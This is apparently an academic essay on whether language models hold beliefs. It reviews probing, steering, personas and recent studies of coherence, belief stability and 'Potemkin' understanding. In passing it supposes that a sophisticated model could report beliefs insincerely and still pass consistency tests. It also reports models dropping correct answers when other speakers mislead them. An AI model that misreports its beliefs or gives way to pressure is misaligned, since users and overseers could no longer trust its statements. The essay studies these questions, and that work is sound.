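The large models did well on accuracy. Steering along the probes' directions reliably changed what the models did next, which is evidence of use. To test coherence, Mendozza and Søgaard calibrated the probes, so that a verdict of 70 per cent should be right about 70 per cent of the time, and tried them on datasets not used in training. Coherence was only moderate. For uniformity, training probes on varied data produced directions that worked consistently across subjects. The results were especially encouraging for single attention heads.

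These results go well beyond Azaria and Mitchell's, because a probe can predict truth from information the model never uses, and steering helps to rule that out. But steering would also change the output if the direction represented "widely believed" instead of "true". The uniformity result depended on varied training data, which leaves open whether the models have one general marker for truth or several that a single direction fits fairly well. We would find about the same "moderate" coherence in people, but it would matter a great deal whether the failures were like Lewis's or like the one about seven and two.

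Mendozza and Søgaard claim only that their results fit some standard accounts of belief, such as minimal functionalism, on which any state that plays roughly the role of a belief is a belief. Someone who thinks belief also requires something more, such as consciousness, could accept all their data without concluding that language models have beliefs.

### Behaviour or internal states

An interpretationist wouldn't need any of these probes. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman have applied interpretationism to ChatGPT. On this view, a model has a belief if the best interpretation of its behaviour includes that belief, however it is stored and even if no single internal state corresponds to it. Inconsistent answers then raise the same problem as Ben's remarks about his party, and an interpretationist can give much the same response.

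Goldstein and Levinstein start from internal representations instead. In Friedman and Duede's account, they argue that models have such representations according to several philosophical theories. They also argue that it is easier to infer beliefs from these representations than from behaviour, because we have much less behavioural evidence about models than about people but can inspect everything inside a model. Even so, they think it is unclear whether models use their representations of truth in the way that belief requires. Their point about behavioural evidence is also weaker than it was, because models now write and run programs and carry out long tasks as well as chat, which gives an interpreter much more evidence.

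Friedman and Duede doubt that being able to read every number in a model tells us what the numbers represent. They think researchers' findings depend on what the researchers look for. Their example is a model that learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. Probes for black and white squares gave very different results from probes that sorted the game by whose turn it was.

Friedman and Duede's main worry is that probes can't distinguish belief from acceptance. To accept something, in Michael Bratman's sense, is to treat it as true for some practical purpose, whether or not one believes it. A lawyer might accept that her client is innocent while she prepares his defence. Acceptance guides what a person does, fits with the other things she accepts and can concern any subject, so a similar state in a model could pass most of Herrmann and Levinstein's tests. Friedman and Duede say that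 philosophers tell the two apart by varying the circumstances. What someone believes should change only in response to evidence, while what she accepts may change with what is at stake. So they want researchers to study a model's behaviour across many situations, using internal tools such as probes as part of that study and not as a substitute for it.

Changing the stakes is not a decisive test of whether a model believes a claim or only accepts it in some contexts. Suppose a model identifies a mushroom as edible in a quiz but won't tell a cook that it is safe. A person could do the same without changing her belief. If she is 95 per cent sure that the mushroom is edible, and a right answer in the quiz scores 1 while a wrong one scores −1, answering "edible" has an expected value of $0.95-0.05=0.9$. If a good meal is worth 1 and poisoning someone is worth −100, serving the mushroom has an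 expected value of $0.95-5=-4.05$. To tell whether her belief had changed, we would need to measure her confidence in each situation. A good probe might do that for a model, which is a reason to combine probing with changing the stakes.

Fragmented beliefs make the comparison even harder, as Friedman and Duede recognise. Lewis's answer about the railroad changed with his surroundings, but he wasn't accepting one answer for convenience. To tell cases like his from acceptance, we would have to vary the stakes of a conversation while keeping its wording and topic the same, then do the reverse.

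We can also use a model's behaviour to test what it says about its own reasons. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) have models choose between two profiles that differ in several graded attributes. They compare the attribute that a model says mattered most with the one that best explains its choices. If a model claimed to care most about job applicants' experience but consistently chose the one who asked for the lower salary, we would have good reason to doubt its stated belief about itself.

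Thomas Hofweber and co-authors argue in *Are Language Models Rational?* that norms of coherence apply to some language models and not to others, so only some models do anything wrong when their beliefs conflict. The two stages of training may explain why. A base model that continues a flat-earth pamphlet in one place and an astronomy textbook in another has done both jobs properly, even though the two texts contradict each other. If developers have trained a model to give honest answers and it contradicts itself in the same way, at least one of its answers is a failure. But this doesn't tell us which models have beliefs, or what those beliefs are, because whether someone ought to be consistent is a different question from what she believes, as in the case of Anna and her preface.

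### The network, the conversation and the persona

All of this assumes that we know whose belief it is. Imagine a museum has a chatbot play a London doctor of 1850. A visitor asks what causes cholera, and the doctor replies that foul air does and that water has nothing to do with it. When the visitor asks the chatbot to drop the role and answer again, it says that people usually catch cholera from contaminated water.

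| If the believer is ... | It believes that ... | The two answers are ... |
|---|---|---|
| the trained network | water is harmless, and water spreads cholera | a contradiction |
| this one conversation | water is harmless, and later that water spreads cholera | a change of mind |
| a persona | water is harmless (the doctor), or water spreads cholera (the assistant) | a disagreement between two believers |

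Each answer means the same thing in every row, and the two can't both be true. The rows differ only in who the believer is. We don't have to accept any of them, though, because the doctor may be only a character in a performance, and an actor who plays Macbeth doesn't believe that he is king of Scotland.

A model can also describe a belief without speaking for the person who holds it. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, tell models that Anna believes a cup is blue but that it is actually red. Capable models answer "blue" when asked what Anna believes and "red" when asked about the cup, an ability the paper traces to two separable mechanisms inside the model. Both answers are true, though they would seem to conflict if only the colours were recorded. The doctor's case is harder because he says that water is harmless, and nothing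 in his answer marks this as somebody else's opinion.

The trained network is the most obvious bearer of a language model's beliefs, because it is the same in every conversation. But its weights are usually fixed while people use it, so it learns nothing from what they say. If one user says a meeting is on Thursday and another says it is on Friday, the network has no view about when the meeting is, only a tendency to go along with whichever day the user gave in that conversation.

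It is natural to attribute some beliefs to a conversation. Herrmann and Levinstein note that models can learn from what they read in a conversation, and that standard models retain none of this when a new conversation begins. They suggest it might be reasonable to expect beliefs to be somewhat stable within a conversation, though they leave the question open, and they hesitate to require this when the weights change.

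Whether we treat the network or each conversation as the believer affects how we should count conflicting answers. Suppose we ask a model the same yes-or-no question in 1,000 new conversations, and it answers yes in 700 and no in 300. If the network is the believer, it may be about 70 per cent confident, or it may be divided, with different wordings bringing out different answers. If each conversation is a believer, we have asked 1,000 believers one question each. Two conversations chosen at random would disagree with a probability of about $2\times0.7\times0.3=0.42$, but none has contradicted itself. To find out whether any would, we must ask more than one question in the same conversation.

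Personas don't correspond to either of these. The doctor could appear in hundreds of conversations, and one conversation could include him, a rival doctor and the assistant. A persona is therefore a pattern in what the model says, and we need evidence that the pattern is there. Otherwise we could excuse any contradiction by inventing another believer, just as we could make Ben consistent by supposing he had two Brunos in mind. Norby's complaint about fragments applies here too. If the doctor is a real pattern, he should also recommend clearing away rubbish to get rid of the smell, and see no point in boiling water. If he were as likely to recommend boiling water as clearing away rubbish, calling him a persona would add nothing to a list of his answers.

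Personas also differ from fragments in what happens when conflicting views are considered together. When Lewis put his beliefs about Princeton together, he had to give one up. The assistant can discuss the doctor's opinion and call it mistaken without either of them having to change their view. We would expect this of two believers, or of one believer and a role it plays. If we pointed out the conflict and the assistant instead withdrew the doctor's statement as its own error, crediting both answers to one believer would be more natural.

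No single bearer of belief will suit every purpose. A company deciding whether to release a model needs to know what the network will produce in future conversations, while someone who has just told a chatbot the date of a meeting needs to know what the chatbot has registered in that conversation.

### Bananas and the book

Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the model Claude, more radically doubt that there is one believer to find. According to *AI models don't have a unified "self"*, The Decoder's summary of a report by MIT Technology Review, Claude uses one mechanism to know that bananas are yellow and another to confirm that the sentence "Bananas are yellow" is true. Josh Batson, a research scientist at Anthropic, compares the model to a book that says on page 5 that the best food is pizza and on page 17 that it is pasta. He thinks it would be silly to ask what the book really thinks.

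The Decoder adds that the two mechanisms aren't connected, which seems to be its own interpretation of the report. That is a much stronger claim than saying they work differently, because two mechanisms can work differently and still draw on the same information.

The finding probably comes from *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025), by Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, including Batson. They developed a method for explaining why attention heads attend to some tokens and not others. In one example, they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku what year the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. They found a feature that marks an option as the correct answer, and a small group of heads that attend to whichever option has it. To check this, they weakened the feature on B and added it to one of the wrong options, then looked at how the model's answer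 changed.

This is the kind of evidence that Herrmann and Levinstein's use criterion requires, although it comes from a single question. Something in the model marks an answer as correct, and the model uses that mark to choose its reply. But a model could complete the sentence "The Second World War ended in" without marking anything as correct. Answering the question and completing the sentence would then differ in the way the two mechanisms for bananas do.

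For people, too, recalling a name and judging a suggested one are different tasks. Lucille managed only the second with "Gretl", but we don't conclude that she has no beliefs about the von Trapps. We could tell Claude a story in which bananas are blue and see whether it both calls them blue and judges "Bananas are blue" true of the story. If the answers always changed together, we could speak of one belief with two uses. If one often changed without the other, an access table with separate rows for completing sentences and judging them would describe Claude better. That result would also count against uniformity, since a probe that worked for one task might fail for the other.

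Batson's comparison is a good warning against assuming a single believer behind every answer. But it gives us no reason to think that the answers lack content, since we can tell that pages 5 and 17 contradict each other only because we know what each one means.

The comparison also doesn't show that models have no beliefs. A book has no beliefs because its sentences don't affect one another or guide any action. Crossing out page 5 won't alter page 17. Removing the contradictions wouldn't help, since even if the publisher corrected page 17 so that every page favoured pizza, the book still wouldn't believe that pizza was best. Steering a model does change its later output, and what a user says early in a conversation affects later answers. These differences in use would remain however often the model contradicted itself.

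A book with many authors is a better comparison. If one food critic wrote page 5 and another wrote page 17, each critic has a favourite food even though the book doesn't. Batson suggests something like this when he says that you might be talking to Claude "and then it wanders off", leaving you with something else. If that is right, the first answer could still express a belief, but whatever gives the next answer might not share it.

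## The case for judging a model's stated beliefs one fragment at a time

We can learn what a food critic likes from the pages she wrote, even if other critics wrote the rest of the book and disagreed with her. Fragment-level evaluation applies the same idea to language models. We judge what a model believes from its answers in a limited range of topics and conditions, without checking the rest. The argument for doing so has three premises:

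1. Within a specified range of topics and prompts, the model's answers hang together.
2. One belief state predicts those answers, including answers that we did not use to infer it.
3. Conflicts outside the range do not change this.
4. So we are justified in attributing the belief to the model within that range.

We have to specify the range before we look at the answers. Otherwise we could take any contradictory set, discard the awkward answers and call whatever was left the range. We need premise (2) because two answers can agree by luck. If we can work out an opinion from some answers and use it to predict others, luck becomes a poor explanation. Premise (3) generalises from people like Ben, whose confusion about the date gave us no reason to reconsider where he thought the party was.

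### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested something close to the first two premises. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains. In the medical domain, each case is a patient's profile, such as a 70-year-old man with no diabetes and a body mass index of 24.4, and the question is whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. In the second, each case is the transcript of an unfinished game of Werewolf, where players try to work out which of them are secretly werewolves, and the question is whether a particular player is one. In the third, each case describes a survey experiment, and the question is whether one group of participants gave a higher average answer than the other. In one experiment, some people read that the stock market was rising and others read about mobile phone networks, then both groups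 said how blue-collar workers were doing.

Each model answered 16 prompts about each case. Three asked how likely the claim was, as a number, on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", or as a choice among five ranges. The other 13 asked for a decision. One of these simply asked, for instance, whether to screen the patient. The remaining 12 combined four levels of risk with three ways of describing the choice. At one level, the model had to screen the patient if the probability of disease was at least 10 per cent, or to treat a missed case as nine times as bad as a needless screening, or to say whether to accept a bet that gained 9 points if the patient had the disease and lost 1 point if not. Anyone who maximises expected value should treat these as the same decision. If the probability is $p$, a bet that gains $r$ points or loses 1 is worth taking when

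$$pr>1-p,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p>\frac{1}{r+1},$$

which is 10 per cent when $r=9$.

Smolin and Wilder suppose that a single hidden number $z$, between 0 and 1, lies behind all 16 answers to a case. They interpret it as the model's degree of belief. For a yes-or-no prompt $j$, their formula is

$$\log\frac{P(\text{yes}\mid z)}{P(\text{no}\mid z)}=\alpha_j+\beta_j\log\frac{z}{1-z},\qquad \beta_j>0.$$

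The hidden number $z$ varies from case to case, while $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ are fixed for each prompt. These two parameters determine the value of $z$ at which the model is equally likely to say yes or no, and $\beta_j$ also determines how sharply its answers change around that point. Suppose the prompt is to screen any patient with at least a 10 per cent chance of disease, and the model is equally likely to say yes or no at exactly 10 per cent. Some invented values of $\beta_j$ show its effect.

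| Degree of belief $z$ | Chance of "screen" if $\beta_j=1$ | Chance of "screen" if $\beta_j=3$ |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 32% | 10% |
| 10% | 50% | 50% |
| 20% | 69% | 92% |
| 50% | 90% | 99.9% |

In the formula, a higher $z$ can only make "yes" more likely. Without such a restriction, the result would mean very little, because a single number can encode any behaviour if we can read it however we like. Its digits could list the model's answers, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. For the numerical reports, Smolin and Wilder assume that the model's stated probabilities scatter around $z$ itself.

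They estimated the prompts' parameters from some of the cases and kept a fifth for testing. For each test case, they inferred $z$ from the three likelihood judgments and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. One of their measures of success was concordance, the probability that the predictions correctly rank two cases where the model's actual answers differed. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect prediction 1. Highly capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions accounted for 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in their answers. Weaker models scored much lower.

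Smolin and Wilder tested whether the answers depended on a second hidden number, such as how serious a case seemed, as well as on how likely the disease was. A version with two hidden numbers did not predict the answers noticeably better, and neither did one with more flexible curves in place of the formula.

So far, the predictions concerned new cases but familiar kinds of prompt. In a harder test, Smolin and Wilder made all the decision prompts share one $\alpha$ and one $\beta$, and used the threshold $\tau_j$ that the prompt itself implied:

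$$\log\frac{P(\text{yes}\mid z)}{P(\text{no}\mid z)}=\alpha+\beta\left(\log\frac{z}{1-z}-\log\frac{\tau_j}{1-\tau_j}\right).$$

They could then fit the formula to two ways of describing a decision and predict answers to the third, do the same with domains, or do both at once. When they inferred $z$ from the model's other decisions, concordance for the most capable models was close to 1, and the predictions accounted for roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the variation. An observer who had seen only how such a model voted in Werewolf and how it forecast experiments could therefore use a few of its answers about a patient to predict the rest.

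Weaker models lost much more accuracy in this test. Their answers rose with $z$, but weakly and noisily, and changed between equivalent descriptions of the same decision. These models often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to follow the corresponding threshold rule, an effect that largely disappeared in the strongest models. Smolin and Wilder note that this needn't be irrational, because it could be risk aversion. They suggest that even the weaker models have degrees of belief, but not in a form that matches the probabilities in the prompts, much as a person can tell which of two rooms is warmer without knowing the temperature of either.

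The comparison may even overstate the coherence of some weaker models, because Smolin and Wilder used only cases where a program could read all 16 answers. For Llama 3.1 70B, this left 63 per cent of the Werewolf cases. If the model's unreadable answers were also its most confused ones, the remaining answers make it look more coherent than it is.

A more serious limit is that every question in the study has only two possible answers. A single number can describe someone's confidence about a yes-or-no question, but most opinions are more complicated. In one of the Werewolf games, the model sees the game as Alex, who knows that he is not a werewolf and that two of the other six surviving players are. A full opinion would cover the 15 possible pairs. If we asked for the probability that each of the six is a werewolf, the answers should add up to 2, since two of them are. A model could act coherently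 on its suspicion of each player and still give answers that added up to 3. Smolin and Wilder did not test this, so their results support premise (1) only for prompts about one claim, not for everything a model would say about the same game.

### The same model after different reasoning

Premise (1) also has to specify whether its range covers one conversation or many. Smolin and Wilder investigated this with Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. They sampled five separate pieces of reasoning from each model for each of 30 cases, without asking for a number. They then continued each piece in five independent ways and asked for a probability each time, which gave 750 answers per model in each domain.

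About half of the variation among answers to the same case came from which piece of reasoning they followed. If the reasoning made no difference, answers that followed the same piece would be no more alike than answers that followed different pieces. An even split would arise, for example, if the averages for the five branches typically differed from the overall average by 10 percentage points, and the answers within each branch typically differed from that branch's average by 10 as well.

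In a second version, Smolin and Wilder sampled 20 pieces of reasoning per case and gave all 16 prompts after each. This let them predict a branch's decisions from likelihood judgments in the same branch or a different one, and likelihood judgments from decisions in the same way. Predictions from a different branch had some success, so the branches had a good deal in common, but predictions from the same branch were generally better, sometimes much better.

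This suggests that some opinions belong to the model and others to a particular conversation. A model may be disposed to think that a certain patient is probably healthy, but in one conversation it may reason its way to the opposite view and act on that view consistently. To predict what it will do next in that conversation, we should use the answers it gives after this reasoning. Conflict between two conversations is compatible with premise (1) when the range is a single conversation, but it would count against the premise if we had claimed that all conversations would agree.

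### Truthful reports that break the rules of probability

Asking 16 questions about every belief would be slow, and asking for a probability and taking the answer at face value would be simpler. Smolin and Wilder found that, for the best models, one reported probability had over 90 per cent of the above-chance predictive power of the other answers combined. If the other answers together gave a concordance of 0.90, where chance is 0.50, the reported probability alone would give more than 0.86.

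Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, ask when such a report could be the belief behind a model's decisions. Herrmann and Levinstein worried that a model may not care about money, so Yamin and colleagues assume nothing about what it wants except that its preferences depend on the action and the outcome. They also allow for some randomness in its choices. Two things still follow if the model holds the belief it reports and acts on it.

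The report should include all the model's information about the outcome that affects its choice. Suppose a model estimates that each of 100 patients has a 30 per cent chance of heart disease. If its diagnoses depend only on that figure, the patients it diagnoses with heart disease should be no more likely to have it than the others. If 40 per cent of the patients it diagnoses and 20 per cent of the others turn out to have it, the model used information that its report left out.

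Second, a model's decisions should move in the right direction as the probability it reports rises. A model that diagnosed heart disease more often at 20 per cent than at 60 per cent could hardly be acting on those figures.

Yamin and colleagues ran both tests on GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning effort, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. In four diagnostic tasks, on heart disease, diabetes, fever and crying in infants, the models could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. All 16 combinations of model and task failed the first test, because the decisions carried at least some information about the outcome beyond the reported probability. On average, adding the decision to the reported probability reduced the error in predicting the outcome by only 5 or 6 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 and both versions of GPT-5, but by 15 per cent for Llama 4 Scout, though these averages are uncertain. On the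 second test, decisions clearly moved in the right direction in nine combinations, and Llama's decisions about fever clearly violated the test's condition. The other six combinations were compatible with a weaker version of that condition.

The failures on the first test may partly reflect its design. Yamin and colleagues asked for the probability and the decision in separate conversations, so that neither could influence the other. But the branching experiment suggests that a model can form different beliefs about the same patient in different conversations. If so, the reported probability is only a rough guide to the belief behind the decision, and the decision will carry extra information even if the model acts perfectly on its belief in each conversation. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) describes a partial remedy, which is to ask for the probability five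 times, without mentioning actions or payoffs, and average the answers. This should reduce the noise in the report, although the belief behind the decision may still differ from the average.

Yamin and colleagues also tested whether the reported probabilities fit together. Suppose a model says that a patient has a 30 per cent chance of heart disease. It also says that there is a 50 per cent chance that he smokes, that his risk is 50 per cent if he does and 20 per cent if he doesn't. These answers break the laws of probability, which require his overall risk to be

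$$0.5\times0.5+0.5\times0.2=0.35.$$

The models typically made much larger errors of this kind than a simple statistical program trained on the true probabilities. Models that did well on the tests of belief and action did not necessarily do well here.

Yamin and colleagues argue that a decision-maker can truthfully hold beliefs that break the laws of probability, so the models may still have believed the figures they reported. This seems right. Suppose a doctor gives the four figures above and refers any patient whose risk is more than 32 per cent. Because she puts this patient's risk at 30 per cent, she doesn't refer him. If we corrected her figure to 35 per cent to make her coherent, we would predict a referral that she doesn't make. Her answers show what she currently thinks, even though their inconsistency means she should change her mind about something.

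This supports premise (3), at least where the conflict is with closely related beliefs and the model still acts on the one it reports. But a report that passes the tests may still be insincere, since a sufficiently sophisticated deceiver could pass too. Yamin and colleagues prove that a model passes both tests exactly when some nearly rational agent who held the reported belief would behave the same way. They describe passing as closer to a failure to refute the report than to a proof of it.

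### How a belief holds up beside other claims

Two equally strong beliefs can differ in how stable they are when other claims are considered. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, give the example of a model that is equally confident that Paris is in France and that Oslo is in Norway, but also finds it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden. They adapt the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb's idea that a belief should remain probable given anything the believer doesn't reject.

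To measure this, Dies and colleagues use probes that sort statements into true, false and neither. A model believes a statement if the probe classifies its internal state as "true", and suspends judgment if the probe says "neither". The threshold $t$ is the lowest probability of "true" that the probe gives to any statement the model believes. They then feed the model sentences of the form "Given *x*, *P*" and use another probe to estimate how probable *P* is given *x*. The graded stability of a belief *P* is

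$$\gamma(P)=\frac{\text{number of claims }x\text{ with }\Pr(P\mid x)>t}{\text{number of claims }x},$$

where *x* ranges over all the other claims that the model doesn't disbelieve.

Suppose the threshold is 0.50, a model gives "Oslo is in Norway" a probability of 0.80, and there are only four other claims it doesn't disbelieve. These figures are invented, but the third claim is one of the meaningless ones the researchers included to see whether models would suspend judgment.

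| Other claim *x* | Probability that *x* is false | Probability of "Oslo is in Norway" given *x* | Above 0.50? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surat is in India | 0.02 | 0.79 | yes |
| Paris is in France | 0.01 | 0.80 | yes |
| Norminsk is in Jamoates | 0.10 | 0.74 | yes |
| Oslo is in Sweden | 0.40 | 0.45 | no |

The belief survives three of the four claims, so its stability is 0.75. If the model's belief about Paris survived every claim it was paired with, its stability would be 1, even if the model started out no more confident of it than of the other belief.

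Dies and colleagues applied the measure to 12 open models, released between February 2024 and March 2025, with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters. The statements were about the locations of cities, the uses of drugs and the meanings of words. Average stability for a typical model was 0.88 for cities, 0.71 for drugs and 0.74 for words. A model's confidence in a statement on its own predicted less than half of the variation in stability.

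They also tested whether the probabilities for each pair of statements were coherent. On their account of conditionals, "Given *x*, *P*" is true exactly when *P* is true and *x* is not false. Coherence therefore requires, among other things, that

$$\Pr(P)-\Pr(x\text{ is false})\ \le\ \Pr(P\mid x)\ \le\ \Pr(P).$$

All four rows of the table pass. The first row would have failed if it had shown a fall to 0.45. The model gives "Surat is in India" only a 0.02 probability of being false, so the probability of the claim about Oslo could not coherently fall below 0.78.

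This leaves very little room for error, so it isn't surprising that at most 0.21 per cent of pairs were exactly coherent for any model and subject. Most pairs needed only small corrections, typically 1.5 percentage points per probability for cities, 5.2 for drugs and 6.2 for words. But even a small correction can move a probability across the threshold, so Dies and colleagues don't claim that the stability scores would stay the same after correction. And as with Ben's guests, probabilities that are coherent in pairs may not be coherent all together.

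The inequality also implies that a confident belief can coherently fall below the threshold only if the model gives the other claim a substantial chance of being false. An unstable belief is therefore sometimes a sign of incoherence. If a belief loses most of its support beside a claim the model firmly accepts, the model's verdict on the statement alone doesn't cohere with its verdict on the statement beside that claim.

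The same statements tended to be unusually stable or unstable across different models, even after Dies and colleagues allowed for how confident each model was. The correlation was positive for 99 per cent of pairs of models, though usually modest, at around 0.2 to 0.3. Because all the models received the same statements and the same kind of probe, something about the wording of a statement or how the probes work could produce this pattern by itself. The researchers therefore warn against inferring that the models organise their beliefs in similar ways.

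The models' behaviour is better evidence that stability is real. Dies and colleagues paired statements that a model believed about equally strongly but with different stability. They asked the model whether each was true, then three times expressed doubt and asked it to check again. After each challenge, they measured how far the probability of its original answer had moved in either direction. The less stable belief moved more on average in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject. If stability were irrelevant and the combinations were independent, the probability of this happening in at least 30 would be about 1 in 29,000. However, the combinations aren't fully independent, because the models share statements, and most of the individual results are inconclusive. The 95 per cent interval for the difference in movement was wholly above zero in 11 combinations, wholly below it in one,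 and included zero in the other 24. The effects were also small, with medians of 1 to 3 percentage points.

The measure could help show how widely a fragment-level evaluation applies. If a belief survives alongside nearly every other claim in its subject, we have some reason to expect the same answer when the conversation turns to related matters. But high stability doesn't make a belief true or reasonable. As Dies and colleagues point out, a false belief that resisted all counterevidence would be very stable.

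### Objections to the premises

A sceptic about premise (1) could say that the answers are consistent only because the prompts make them so. Smolin and Wilder told the models to reason before answering. A model could therefore write that a patient's risk is about 15 per cent, compare that figure with the 10 per cent threshold in the prompt, and recommend screening. On this view, the study measured how well models follow instructions, which would also explain why the stronger ones did better.

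This may well describe how a conversation moves from an estimate to a decision. But a person who estimates a risk and then acts on the estimate is acting on a belief, and it would be odd to deny that a model is doing the same just because it wrote out the calculation. The objection also doesn't address the agreement between prompts. A model answering the betting prompt couldn't see its answer to the screening prompt, yet each answer helped to predict the other. The model must have had a fairly steady tendency to draw the same conclusion from the same profile. The weaker models received the same instructions and were much less predictable, so the prompts alone don't guarantee coherence.

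Premise (2) has a larger gap. The hidden number measures how strongly a model believes something, but the experimenters' prompts supply the content of the belief. Suppose a model took "chronic kidney disease" to include sudden kidney failure after an injury. All 16 prompts use that phrase, so the model would misunderstand them all in the same way, and one number would predict its answers just as well as if it had understood the phrase correctly. Success in a new domain doesn't close this gap, because only the relation between a degree of belief and a threshold carries over from Werewolf to medicine, and that relation doesn't depend on what the belief is about.

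To find out what the model means, we would have to ask neighbour questions, whose answers are closely tied to the claim under test. For example, we could ask whether someone whose kidneys failed last week and have since recovered has chronic kidney disease. A molecularist would expect a few such answers to establish what the model means. An atomist would want to know which patients lead the model to give a high probability, and the medical records could help show this. Smolin and Wilder compared the models' decisions with the true outcomes and found that, for capable models, the decisions carried little information about who was ill beyond what the hidden number contained. This suggests that the hidden number is a good summary, but a number that tracked kidney trouble in general, rather than chronic kidney disease specifically, might pass the same test.

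How much this matters depends on the word. Few people will doubt that a model that can explain chronic kidney disease in detail is referring to the right disease. But if the claim is that a drug is "safe" or a policy is "fair", we could find the model's answers very predictable and still be unsure what it had asserted.

The stability results are the hardest evidence to reconcile with premise (3). Beliefs about cities had an average stability of 0.88. Each was tested alongside about 1,200 other claims, so on average about 145 of those claims pushed it below the threshold. The full dataset has only about four statements about each real city, so nearly all of those 145 must concern other places. It seems that a model's support for "Oslo is in Norway" can fail alongside claims that have no bearing on Oslo. If irrelevant claims on the same subject can do this, we can't assume that conflicts in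 more distant subjects are harmless.

Part of the effect may come from the measurement. When Dies and colleagues instead estimated the conditional probabilities by probing sentences that joined the two statements with "and", the stability scores moved much closer to 1. The two methods ranked beliefs similarly but gave different estimates of how often a belief fails, so the figure of 145 could be far too high. In the challenge experiment, which relied on the models' answers, the movements were small.

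Even if the figure is right, it measures how strongly the model believes the claim. We can say that support for "Oslo is in Norway" fell beside a claim about Surat only if the sentence means the same in both contexts, so the result can't show that distant claims change its content. It does show that we have to specify the surrounding text when we say what the model believes. A model that affirms the claim when we ask about it alone, but wavers when we mention Surat first, believes it in a narrower range of contexts than "questions about cities".

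## When a single answer misleads about what a model believes

A remark about Surat might make a model slightly less sure that Oslo is in Norway, and other remarks can make a model abandon an answer it has given correctly thirty times in a row. When an answer that looked like a belief fails a wider test, we may have misjudged its content, the model's attitude to it, the conditions in which the model holds it, or who or what holds it. It helps to know which, because a model that misunderstands a word has a different problem from one that agrees with whoever spoke last.

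### Right answers without their neighbours

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, found 995 questions that the model Qwen3-30B answered correctly in all 30 attempts. One asked which Brazilian was a vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012 (Marcelo Viana). They then added misleading material to the prompts. For example, when other speakers in the conversation agreed on Jacob Palis, the model switched to Palis. Accuracy on the 995 questions fell to 33.8 per cent.

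Xu and colleagues suspected that a fact is easier to dislodge when the model knows little about related facts. They collected 2,000 facts from science, the arts, social science and sport, and wrote about eight neighbour questions for each. If $\hat p_0$ is how often a model answers the main question correctly, and $\hat p_1,\dots,\hat p_m$ are the same figures for the neighbours, their measure is

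$$S=\hat p_0\,(\hat p_1\hat p_2\cdots\hat p_m)^{1/m}.$$

Suppose a model always gets the main question right and gets four neighbouring questions right 100, 100, 90 and 10 per cent of the time. The ordinary average for the neighbours is 75 per cent, but the score is 0.55, because multiplying the figures gives more weight to the one bad result. A single neighbour that the model never gets right would reduce the score to zero.

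They then took facts that four models already answered with perfect consistency, and compared the 35 per cent with the highest scores to the 35 per cent with the lowest. After one piece of misleading material from other speakers, accuracy fell by 11 to 19 per cent for the high-scoring facts, depending on the model, and by 23 to 29 per cent for the low-scoring ones. So neighbour questions reveal something that repeating the main question doesn't. But the models still got more than 70 per cent of the low-scoring facts right, so a low score is hardly proof that the belief was never there. (The fall to 33.8 per cent was much larger, presumably because that test applied more pressure.)

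It can also be reasonable to change an answer when others disagree. If several people who seemed to know about mathematics told us the answer was Palis, we might well believe them. Tests in which the other speakers only make true statements about the wrong person are more informative, because those statements give the model no reason to change its answer. Yet as they accumulated, Qwen3's accuracy kept falling sharply for low-scoring facts and stayed fairly steady for high-scoring ones.

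The thirty right answers were misleading about how consistently the model would give that answer in other conversations, not about the content of its belief. Mrs. T no longer knew what an assassination was, but a model can know what a vice-president is without knowing most of Viana's career. Repeating a bare question shows only what the model says when nobody suggests another answer, and three thousand repetitions would show no more than thirty did.

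### Definitions that a model cannot apply

GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme, the first and third lines rhyme, as do the second and fourth. It then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and when asked whether the word rhymed, it correctly answered that it didn't. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to introduce a general problem with testing models as we test people.

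An exam can't ask about every possible haiku. It works because people misunderstand haiku in only a few ways. Someone who thinks that the middle line has eight syllables will define the form wrongly and will also write haiku that are wrong in the same way, so the definition alone exposes the mistake. Mancoridis and colleagues treat an interpretation of a concept as a function $f$ that says of each possible example whether it counts. If $f^*$ is the correct interpretation and $\mathcal F_h$ contains all the interpretations that people might have, a good set of exam questions $S$ satisfies

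$$f\in\mathcal F_h\ \text{ and }\ f(x)=f^*(x)\ \text{for all }x\in S\quad\Rightarrow\quad f=f^*.$$

If a model can have an interpretation outside $\mathcal F_h$, it may pass the exam and still misuse the concept.

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. But when they had to produce an example of a concept they had defined correctly, they failed 40 per cent of the time, and they failed equally often when they had to edit an example so that it did or didn't qualify. When they had to judge whether an example qualified, they were wrong about 28 per cent of the time, which the paper reports as a failure rate of 0.55 on a scale where 1 means guessing.

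These failures could mean that a model has a definite but mistaken idea of a concept, or that it has no single idea of it. To find out, Mancoridis and colleagues had models produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked them in a separate query whether it was an instance. GPT-4o's answers conflicted in about 32 per cent of cases. No single interpretation of the concept, right or wrong, fits both answers when they conflict, so for at least some concepts the model's correct definition gave a false impression of settled content.

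In the rhyme example, GPT-4o's explanation of rhyme agreed with its verdict on its own attempt. This suggests that it knew what a rhyme was but lacked the skill to produce one, which makes the example less worrying. Mancoridis and colleagues think that no human would give that combination of answers, but plenty of people can explain iambic pentameter, fail to write a line of it and hear that they have failed. A molecularist would probably care more about whether a model recognises examples than whether it can compose them.

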